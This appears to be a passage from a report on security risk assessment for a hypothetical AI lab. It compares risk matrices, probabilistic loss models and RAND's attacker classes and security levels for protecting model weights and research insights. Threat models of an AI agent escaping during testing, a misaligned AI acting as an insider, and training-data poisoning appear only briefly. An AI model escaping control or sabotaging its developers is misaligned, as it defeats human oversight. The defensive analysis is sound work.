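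People also avoid the ends of a scale. The same post reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3s or 4s. If that held for both of Larkfield's scales, and the two scores were independent, about 110 of 200 risks would fall into four cells of the matrix, with scores of 9, 12 or 16. One assessor's choice between a 3 and a 4 could then move a risk past dozens of others.

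Neither finding shows that companies with a matrix make worse decisions than they would without one. The alternative may be a meeting in which the most senior person chooses, and Quinn and colleagues list groupthink and overconfidence among the biases that assessors should look for. The research suggests an easy test, in which two groups at Larkfield could score the same ten risks without talking to each other. If one group gave R1 a likelihood of 2 and the other gave it a 4, the team would know that R1's score could be 10 or 20 depending on who scored it.

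### When a reader sees only the rating

Anthropic uses rating words in its public reports on catastrophic risks from its own models, and these reports show how much an outsider can learn from a word such as "low". They aren't security registers, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) does cover sabotage by a model.

In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument with access to additional non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating. METR was criticising the supporting argument, so the rating could still be correct.

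Anthropic published its next report on August 14. It raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For automated research, a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating "stays" at low but with less conviction. METR had described the February conclusion as "very low", so METR and the blogger disagree about the earlier rating for automated research.

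A reader can infer from the change of word that Anthropic became more worried about misalignment between February and August, if it used the words the same way both times, but not how much more worried. On Larkfield's likelihood scale, a move from 1 to 2 could mean a rise from 0.009 to 0.011 events a year, which hardly matters, or from 0.000001 to 0.05.

A reader also can't assume that "low" means the same thing in every document. On SP 800-30's scale for accidents, a low likelihood means less than once a year but more than once every ten years. Anthropic presumably means something far rarer, since hardly anyone would tolerate a catastrophe that often. Even a small probability of such large harms may be unacceptable, so a reader needs to know roughly how small it is.

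A rating may also change because the company has learned more about an existing risk. According to the commentary, Anthropic retrospectively revised one of its chemical and biological ratings after disclosing a gap in its safeguards. A reader who compared only the ratings in the two reports might think the risk had arisen between them.

The reasons behind a rating are therefore more useful to an outsider than the word used for it. For sabotage, Anthropic's February report sets out separate claims, including what experience with earlier models suggests and what its alignment tests found, and a critic can challenge each one. NIST similarly recommends that assessors note why they gave each qualitative rating, which makes it easier for others to repeat the assessment. If Larkfield writes "2, because all forty researchers passed background checks" beside R1, a later assessor can ask whether that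 is still true and whether background checks are good evidence for the rating.

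## The case for estimating losses in probabilities and money

Some of Larkfield's team would keep the register but replace its scores. The entry for R1, the researcher who copies the weights, has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. They would write "0.02 times a year, at about $500 million each time" instead. A manager can compare that estimate with the price of a control and check it against later events, which isn't possible with a red cell in a matrix.

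Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen made this argument to security teams in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). Users of FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that Jack Jones developed in the 2000s, make a similar argument. Critics often object that security has too little data for probabilities. Supporters usually answer that a score is also an estimate. An assessor who gives R1 a 2 on Larkfield's scale has already judged that researchers will steal the weights between once in 20 years and once in 100 years.

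A company can only check such estimates against events by looking at many estimates together. A year without a theft is almost no evidence for or against a probability of 0.02. But if Larkfield gives 30 unrelated risks a 10% chance each of happening within the year, about three should happen, and if nine do, the estimators were too optimistic.

### Expected annual loss

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) told US federal agencies to estimate how many dollars an event would cost and how often it would happen in a year, then multiply the two to get the expected annual loss. An event that costs $100,000 and happens once every three years has an expected annual loss of about $33,000.

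Under the guideline, estimates needed to be accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. Its cost scale ran from $10 to $100,000,000, and its frequency scale ran from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. It makes little difference whether an event costs $110,000 or $145,000, and a team can refine a figure later if a decision depends on it.

The guideline also covered events that had never happened. In its example, between a hundred and a thousand people know how to divert a payment by changing the recipient's address, with little risk that anyone would notice. Once in 30 years seems too rare and once every ten days too frequent, which leaves once every three years or once every hundred days. The team picks the lower frequency if only one or two hundred people know the method, and the higher one if the number is closer to a thousand or if managers tolerate some dishonesty. The team can make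 this estimate without a record of past thefts, but the result depends on how well it knows its colleagues.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

FAIR divides an expected loss into loss event frequency, which is how often harm occurs in a year, and loss magnitude, which is how much that harm costs. Loss event frequency is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Loss magnitude includes primary losses, which come directly from the event, and secondary losses, which come from the reactions of customers, courts and regulators.

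Larkfield's estimate for R1 shows how the parts combine (all its figures are invented). Forty researchers have standing access to the weights. The team guesses that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to copy them in a given year, which makes 0.02 attempts a year. Every attempt would succeed because nothing would stop the copy. The primary loss is $200 million, mainly because a rival would catch up. The team also estimates a 60% chance of $500 million in secondary losses, which adds $300 million on average, for a total of $500 million.

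A critic can now object to a specific estimate. The head of personnel might think 1 in 2,000 is too low for people whom a foreign state could threaten or bribe. The team can also estimate how much a control would reduce the expected loss. If Larkfield cut the number of researchers with access from forty to ten, it would expect 0.005 attempts a year instead of 0.02. If a rule requiring a second person's approval stopped nine attempts in ten, it would reduce the expected loss from $10 million a year to $1 million. Managers can compare the $9 million reduction with the cost of the two engineers who would build the approval system.

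Splitting an estimate into parts doesn't make the parts more certain, though. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that it is hard to be very confident in a final figure without being very confident in every input. If the true chance for each researcher is 1 in 20,000, Larkfield's expected loss for R1 is ten times too high, however carefully the team estimated the rest.

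### R1 moves to the top

| Risk | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: researcher copies the weights | 0.02 | $500 million | $10 million |
| R2: outsider in the cluster | 0.2 | $30 million | $6 million |
| R3: agent escapes during outside testing | 0.5 | $8 million | $4 million |

R1 now ranks above R2, the reverse of their order in the matrix, even though every figure lies within the band the team chose earlier. The order changed because the scores left out information that mattered, as Cox warned they could. The estimate for R2 still assumes that the intruder doesn't touch the weights.

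These estimates only make sense if everyone agrees on what counts as an event and what period the estimate covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance of harm from at least one interaction over a year is much higher. If the outside firm runs 500 tests a year on Larkfield's agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, Larkfield should expect one escape every two years on average. A manager who hears only the 0.1% chance per test may decide to put off dealing with R3.

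*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. On this definition, the risk also depends on where and how people use the system, so Larkfield would need a new estimate for R3 if it changed testing firms, even if it kept the same agent.

The team doesn't offer a frequency for R4, the tampered software package, or R5, the leak of algorithmic insights. For R1 it could count the people who might do it, but it can't count the strangers behind its software packages, and the known cases of tampering don't include the undiscovered ones. If R4 could happen anywhere from once a century to once a year, and cost anywhere from $1 million to $500 million, its expected annual loss would be between $10,000 and $500 million, so it could rank anywhere in the register.

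The more basic problem with R5 is that it isn't clear what counts as one event. A researcher might mention part of a method at dinner, and a rival might hear the rest from someone else a year later. Larkfield could count conversations, complete methods lost or months of lead lost, and each would give a different frequency.

Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that a very wide range shows the team what to investigate. A few weeks of checking where last year's packages came from might narrow the range for R4 enough to rank it. Until then, a precise-looking figure would make the ranking look better supported than it is.

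### Training people to estimate

Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate something they don't know. Calibration training tries to correct this with questions that have known answers, such as the length of a river. The trainee gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer, then finds out whether it does. If her ranges are the right width, about nine in ten will contain the answer, and she would have only about a 1% chance of getting six or fewer right out of ten. A score that low is therefore a strong sign that she should widen her ranges.

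Hubbard also recommends an imaginary bet. The trainee chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer lies within her range and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure of her range.

An estimator who has learned to judge how uncertain she is about the lengths of rivers may still misjudge how uncertain she is about espionage. Trainees improve because they quickly find out when they are wrong, and nobody gets such feedback on estimates of model-weight theft. Training is therefore good evidence that an estimator understands what "90% sure" means, but weaker evidence that her range for R1 is right.

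### Simulating many years

Once the estimators have given ranges, the team can combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates one year by drawing a frequency and a cost for each risk from its ranges, deciding at random whether the event happens, and adding up the losses. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. A loss exceedance curve plots, for every amount of money, the share of simulated years in which the company lost more than that amount.

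The curve is useful even before the team adds ranges. Suppose that each of Larkfield's three risks has the fixed cost in the table, happens at most once a year and is independent of the others:

| Larkfield loses more than | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| $10 million | 22% |
| $100 million | 2% |

Larkfield's losses average $20 million a year, but it loses $8 million or less in 78% of years and at least $500 million in 2%. A company with $300 million in the bank could easily cover the average loss but would go bankrupt in one of the worst years. Hubbard and Seiersen advise managers to state their tolerance as a probability and an amount, such as no more than a 1% chance of losing over $100 million in a year. R1 alone would put Larkfield over that limit.

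The order of two risks can change depending on which values within their estimated ranges are right. Suppose the estimators are 90% sure that R1 would happen between 0.004 and 0.1 times a year, and 90% sure that each incident would cost between $100 million and $2.5 billion. For R2, their 90% ranges are 0.1 to 0.4 times a year and $15 million to $60 million. If the estimates follow lognormal distributions, in which very high values are possible but rare, the 90% range for R1's expected annual loss runs from about $1 million to about $97 million. R2 has the higher expected loss in about 37% of simulations. The team has some reason to put R1 first, but it shouldn't spend much time defending the order.

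A wide range also lets people choose the number that suits them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how an assessor could use the upper end of a range out of caution, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulatory requirements. At Larkfield, a manager who didn't want to restrict the researchers could quote $1 million for R1, and one who wanted a bigger security budget could quote $97 million. Both would come from the team's own estimate, so the company should decide which figure it will use before anyone sees the results.

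### How much a company should spend

A company should not pay $12 million a year to avoid an expected annual loss of $10 million. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb derived a much lower limit. In their model, a company's expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by what the breach would cost. Spending on security lowers that chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of curve linking spending to the chance of a breach, they proved that the amount spent by that point never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

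Larkfield can see why by trying one such curve on R1. Suppose that $2.5 million a year would halve the expected loss, $5 million would cut it to a third and $10 million to a fifth:

| Yearly spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2.5 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| $5 million | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |

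The lowest total comes from spending $2.5 million, or 25% of the original expected loss. Other curves in the two classes would give a different share, but always below 37%.

The result assumes that the company knows its expected loss and cares only about the average, so a loss that would bankrupt it gets no extra weight. It also assumes that spending reduces the risk in the way the curves describe. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have extended the result to many other curves, while papers by Willemson and Hausken show that it doesn't always hold.

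The 37% limit doesn't hold for a control that does nothing until it is complete. If a system costing $6 million a year would eliminate R1 entirely, Larkfield should buy it, even though that is 60% of the expected loss. The second approval for copying weights is closer to this kind of control than to one whose benefit grows smoothly with spending, since a system that covers half the routes out of the cluster may stop nobody. Larkfield could question a budget above 37% of the expected loss, but it shouldn't treat that figure as a cap.

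### Numbers for AI risks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated the harm that attackers using AI could do to everyone else, rather than what an AI company could lose, but they faced the same shortage of data as Larkfield.

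One model covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small businesses. Without help from AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total cost of about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack.

The estimate of 200 attempts shows how much judgment goes into a single input. A calculation based on a gang's capacity gave 150, one based on the number of known successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs a payment to stay motivated gave 400. Murray and colleagues gave most weight to the first, so they chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. One of their main reasons for publishing numbers is that readers who disagree can say exactly where they think the estimate goes wrong.

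Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated how each part of the model for this scenario would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test task. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a number one third as large. Some experts who disagreed with the group consistently gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but others hardly did.

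Each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. When they tested the model on the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

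The ransomware results from the simulated experts were very uncertain:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely annual loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every test task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Better AI roughly doubles the most likely loss, but the upper end of the first range is about 200 times its lower end. The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases over ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities. That is reasonable, because a mistake about the cost of an attack would affect both rows and partly cancel out in a comparison.

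Some people working on AI risk don't want figures this detailed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a 2025 proposal, similar to the matrix, to use broad bands of likelihood and severity for new or rare disasters with little history. It also describes work by Righetti, who used historical studies, expert judgment and forecasting to turn the results of AI capability tests into probabilities and damage estimates for bioterrorism. Larkfield has tried something similar for R1.

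### Objections to the numbers

Supporters of estimating the probability of weight theft argue that Larkfield has to decide whether to restrict its researchers with or without an estimate, and that any decision implies a view of how likely a theft is. Writing that view down as a number, such as 1 in 2,000, lets colleagues argue about it, though that is no reason to believe the number. Critics say any such number is invented, since there is no confirmed public case to count. Larkfield could look at how often employees at other technology companies steal trade secrets, but those cases include only the thieves who were caught, and few of them had anything as valuable to take.

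Unlike floods, attackers also respond to defences. If Larkfield requires a second approval for every copy of the weights, a state that was bribing a researcher may try to break into the cluster instead, so R2 becomes more likely as R1 becomes less likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals, defenders and police constantly adapt to one another, and their models don't include new defences. Their example is the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them.

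The team could respond by estimating how often anyone steals the weights, across all routes combined, and by revising the figures after every major change. Combining the routes prevents the team from claiming a saving when the thief has only moved to another route. However, it requires the team to work out what a particular attacker would do next, and a table of frequencies doesn't help with that.

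Rare, extreme losses can dominate the average, and their probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that stolen weights lead to a disaster costing $20 billion. That adds $20 million to the expected annual loss, as much as R1, R2 and R3 together. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, it adds only $2 million, and nobody at Larkfield can tell which figure is right. Wide ranges also make the average sensitive to extreme results. Averaged over all the simulations, R1's expected loss is about $26 million instead of $10 million, because a few simulations combine a high frequency with an enormous cost.

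Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. A loss exceedance curve shows that chance, so a manager can see that the average loss comes mostly from a possible disaster. But the far end of the curve, which matters most for R1, is still a guess.

Other people would bear most of that $20 billion, because Larkfield would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes the loss in that model as a loss to the firm, and Larkfield's $500 million likewise covers only the company's own loss. If the theft also did $5 billion of damage to outsiders, counting that damage would raise R1's expected annual loss from $10 million to $110 million, and the 37% limit from $3.7 million to about $40 million.

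Supporters of numerical estimates can say that this is a fault in what the company counts, and that it can include other people's losses. The National Bureau of Standards did something like this in 1979, when its worked example considered how a leaked or late government report would affect the stock markets. But a government agency is supposed to serve the public, while Larkfield's managers answer to shareholders who can lose no more than they invested. The managers would be spending up to $40 million a year mostly to protect strangers, and they may not do that unless the law makes the company pay for the harm.

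## The case for starting from the attacker

The estimate of $10 million a year for R1, the researcher who copies the weights, depends on a guess that each researcher has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying. Some of Larkfield's team think nobody can make that guess well enough to rely on it. They would instead decide which attackers the company must be able to stop, then work out what that would take.

There is good reason to distrust estimates drawn from known cases. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) notes that most advanced hacking groups, such as those working for states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the report said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

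A state's interest can also change faster than a company's defences. A government that ignores Larkfield this year might make the company's next model a top target, but a building that could keep out that government's spies takes years to plan and build. If Larkfield waited for evidence of an attack before starting work on the building, it would finish too late.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, according to the resources behind them:

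| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
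| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A state that can mount an OC5 operation will use a smaller one against most targets. RAND says the most capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so Larkfield could face one even if it isn't anyone's most important target.

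Insiders are hard to rank by money and hacking skill. A dishonest researcher has much less of both than a gang of ten, but she already has access. RAND puts the researcher and the gang in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

### From 38 attack vectors to five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct technique for reaching an asset, and the list includes exploiting outdated software, bribery and military takeover. RAND included most vectors because somebody has used them in a real attack. It included a few based on the experts' testimony or a majority view that a new technique was likely to work.

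The experts then judged how likely an operation in each class was to succeed with each vector. They used a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering 20 percentage points. They assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary commercial security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other techniques as well.

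This approach still uses probabilities. It drops the estimate of how often someone will try, which has the least evidence behind it, and keeps the estimate of what would happen if they did. Each score is for a single operation. If five gangs each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83%.

A simple rule turns the scores into security levels. A control against a particular vector belongs in the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1. These are four of RAND's vectors, with the level that the rule gives:

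| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Attacking through outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

The last row shows how a technique leads to a control. Computers give off radio waves, heat and sound, and in a side-channel attack someone measures these to work out what data the machine is processing. The experts thought this was unrealistic for criminals, giving them a score of 1, but gave an OC4 operation a 2. A company that only wants to stop criminals can therefore skip defences against these attacks, but one that wants SL4 must protect its weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks. At SL5 it adds measures such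 as artificial noise and random delays. If Larkfield aimed for SL4, it could shield the machines that hold the weights, then ask outside specialists to try to pick up a known signal from the next room.

The control's assigned level depends heavily on that score of 2, and side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which the experts disagreed most. Under the rule, the control would have moved to SL5 if the experts had put an OC4 operation's chance at just under 20%, and every company aiming for SL3 would have needed it if they had put a criminal gang's chance at just over 20%.

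RAND also adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, so the levels don't follow the rule exactly. Checking the reputation of outside software, for example, is already part of SL1. The levels are cumulative, and these are some of the controls that each one adds:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | A second proof of identity at login; a log of who accesses sensitive assets |
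| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; occasional tests of employees' integrity; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

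A company can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another, because guards at the datacentre don't protect a forgotten copy of the weights on another server. RAND doesn't tell companies which level to choose, though it designed the levels to fit AI companies' voluntary policies for matching security to the risks of their models.

### Finding the routes into one company

A general list of 38 techniques can't show how someone would use them at Larkfield. Security teams work that out through threat modelling, and one of its oldest tools is the attack tree. The team writes the attacker's goal at the top and the possible routes below it, then divides each route into steps. If the attacker needs every step, the team adds up their costs. An attacker who can choose between routes will probably take the cheapest.

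Suppose Larkfield's team draws a tree for stealing the weights and prices three routes, first as things stand and then with a rule that a second person must approve every copy:

| Route | Cost today | Cost with a second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe a researcher | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Buy an undiscovered software flaw and pay a team to use it | $900,000 | $950,000 |
| Get a spy hired as a researcher | $2,000,000 | $2,600,000 |

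Two of the routes now require a second bribe. The intruder's costs hardly change, because someone already inside the cluster can steal another researcher's password fairly cheaply. The rule raises the cost of the cheapest route to the weights from $600,000 to $950,000, which is still within an OC3 operation's $1 million budget. Larkfield couldn't claim to stop OC3 attackers until it had dealt with the break-in as well. The tree accounts for an attacker who switches routes, which a table of frequencies doesn't.

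Prices like these are a less reliable guide to what an attack costs a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that undiscovered flaws sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million each, but a state that already has a stock of them can use one against Larkfield at little extra cost.

The tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of, so teams use checklists to find more. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. For each part of a system, the team considers how each kind of threat could occur. When considering repudiation, Larkfield might notice that the engineers who run the cluster can also edit its access log, so one of them could copy the weights and erase the evidence.

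Catalogues of known techniques serve the same purpose. ATT&CK lists what attackers have done to ordinary computer systems, and its companion ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. RAND drew on both but organised its own list to focus on weight theft. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) start from a system's weaknesses instead. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, they work through a generative AI system from its training data to the interfaces people use, and identify 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. Their list could help with the AI-specific techniques, which the experts in 2024 were especially uncertain about. But a team can still miss a route after working through all of these lists.

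### Protecting ideas as well as files

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method from weights to algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. Most specialised in security, hardware or espionage, while one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

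The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale, so the score partly measures how much the experts agreed. If all twenty experts thought an attack was only just feasible, they would all say yes and it would get the highest score. If ten thought it was easy and ten thought it was impossible, it would score somewhere in the middle.

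The researchers then calculated gap scores, which compare how capable the attackers seem with how strong the controls seem. If a technique scores 4 for attackers in OC3 and the controls in the matching level score 2, the gap suggests that the level is too weak. If the scores were reversed, the level might require more than companies need. The researchers used these gaps to adjust their draft levels, then collected more comments, including from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum.

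They ended up with 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of the six involve watching, listening or talking to people:

- drawing insights out of employees in conversation
- former employees who take what they know elsewhere
- surveillance from outside the company's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that later causes a model to leak insights

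The experts considered human channels the most serious threat, since a valuable idea can leak in a casual conversation. Several techniques seemed feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords and information from former employees. These techniques require little skill because they rely mainly on mistakes by the company and its staff.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the second level for insights, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it sets up formal compartments with lists of who may enter. At the fourth, it separates the compartments with encryption, so a spy hired into one can't read another's files. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

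These levels build on the ones for weights, but a company can set separate targets for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### The dispute over the top levels

Experts in both studies largely agreed on the first two levels. In 2024, opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that SL3 controls would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that no company could achieve SL5 at the time.

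The SL5 Task Force has since tried to work out what SL5 would take. It published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, so that a company can see what SL5 adds to the controls it already has. An online version, updated on June 4, has 43 controls in ten families.

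In this design, the company trains its models and does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are stored in enclaves on that network, where only approved code can run. Each enclave occupies a single site, and its outgoing connection is too slow to copy the weights out in a reasonable time. To move more data than the connection allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

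Thiergart and colleagues consider a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that states would have strong reasons to steal such a system or to stop a rival from having one. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, they also hope that better security would contain AI systems that escape human control and give researchers time to work on the problem. An expert who thinks SL3 would stop every attacker has no reason to pay for this added security, and neither does a company whose models are well behind the leaders'.

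The task force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to switch now. This approach is sensible given the uncertainty about future models, though the preparations are expensive even if a company never switches.

SL5 might also fail. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a company can secure long-distance links between its sites against a state. They also say the best available methods can't reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data.

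It isn't clear that a company could do this without a government. Private employers can't investigate staff as thoroughly as a government can for a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft's five tiers of vetting as the closest feasible private equivalent, and they ask whether it is enough. A company's own security chief would also certify its buildings, and might feel pressure to approve one the company had already paid for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that some measures at the top two levels may need government help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

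Research could suffer severely. If large transfers have to travel on physical drives, a company may be unable to train one model across several distant datacentres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative workaround, that the sites could exchange their results once a day by drive. At the top level for insights, staff can't work on them remotely and face limits on travel, and the company may have to provide living quarters on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which is much harder if nobody may work in two compartments.

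Experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether strong security was worth the cost for a particular company. They generally didn't dispute that it was needed or that it was expensive. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or good value, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know about attacks that the others don't, or they may overrate shielded rooms because they are used to working in them.

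A company can leave part of this argument until later, but some preparations have to start years ahead:

- **Buildings.** The draft draws on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, which cover walls, entrances and radio shielding.
- **Chips.** Current AI chips lack some of the security features that SL5 requires, and manufacturers need years to add them. Larkfield rents its cluster, so it would probably have to act through its supplier or together with other companies.
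- **People.** It takes time to set up a vetting system and put staff through it.
- **Suppliers.** The company has to investigate the makers of its hardware and software, and at the top level for insights it needs separate supply chains for different compartments.

### How far to trust the levels

Critics can object that the scores are only expert opinion. RAND describes its scores as a rough average and notes that the experts differed more about states than about criminals. The levels that require the most expensive controls are therefore the least certain. Defenders can reply that each judgment is listed separately, so a critic can challenge one score without rejecting the rest. RAND also discarded opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't do something it had already done several times.

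A company can have every control in a level and still fail to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. Both studies relied on experts and published cases, and neither tested whether a company at SL3 could keep out an OC3 operation. RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. SL3 does include test attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and Larkfield should trust the results of those attacks more than a completed checklist.

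The levels also leave out some threats that AI companies face. RAND limited its study to the theft of weights, so it excluded techniques such as poisoning training data to change how a model behaves. Its list covers R4, the tampered software package, only if the attacker wants to steal the weights, not to sabotage the model. But Thiergart and colleagues include sabotage among the threats that SL5 should stop.

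R3, the agent that escapes during outside testing, fits the operational capacity classes even less well, because they measure people, time and money, while an agent already has access and costs almost nothing to run. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI system as a distinct kind of insider, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. They expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against such a system. That may be true for an agent on Larkfield's own isolated network, but R3 happens at another company.

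AI is also making attackers stronger. A group that needed ten skilled people in 2024 may now manage with two and some AI agents. OC3 is defined by what an operation can do, so the definition still works, but more groups can reach that level. The hackers who tried to run an attack through Symantec's decoy wanted AI agents to do this kind of work for free. Nevo also expects AI to help attackers who have fewer resources than states.

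The scores can therefore go out of date even if the definitions don't. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as likely to change very quickly, including tricking employees and guessing passwords. It didn't mark access to large numbers of undiscovered software flaws, for which OC3 attackers scored only 2. That score now looks doubtful, because Lohn described backlogs of new flaws at AI companies, and a gang with a similar model could build its own stock. Larkfield should have experts rescore the vectors at least once a year, because a level that stopped most criminals in 2024 may not do so now.

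### What this means for R1 and R5

R1 is an OC3 threat, so Larkfield needs SL3 to stop it. Bribery gets a 4 for that class, which means a gang trying to bribe someone at an average technology company has a 60% to 80% chance of getting closer to the weights. This is consistent with the team's earlier figure of 1 in 2,000, which included the chance that anyone would try.

At SL3, Larkfield's researchers would run their experiments through software that lets them use the weights but makes them hard to copy. Fewer than forty of them might need access. Some of the experts in 2024 insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that restricted software eases this conflict, because more people can use a model safely if they can't easily copy it.

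Getting a spy hired as a researcher scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so the controls against it start at SL4. One SL4 control is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. If Larkfield's weights fill 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte a day can leave the research cluster, the spy would need 2,000 days to get them all out, by which time they would be worth very little.

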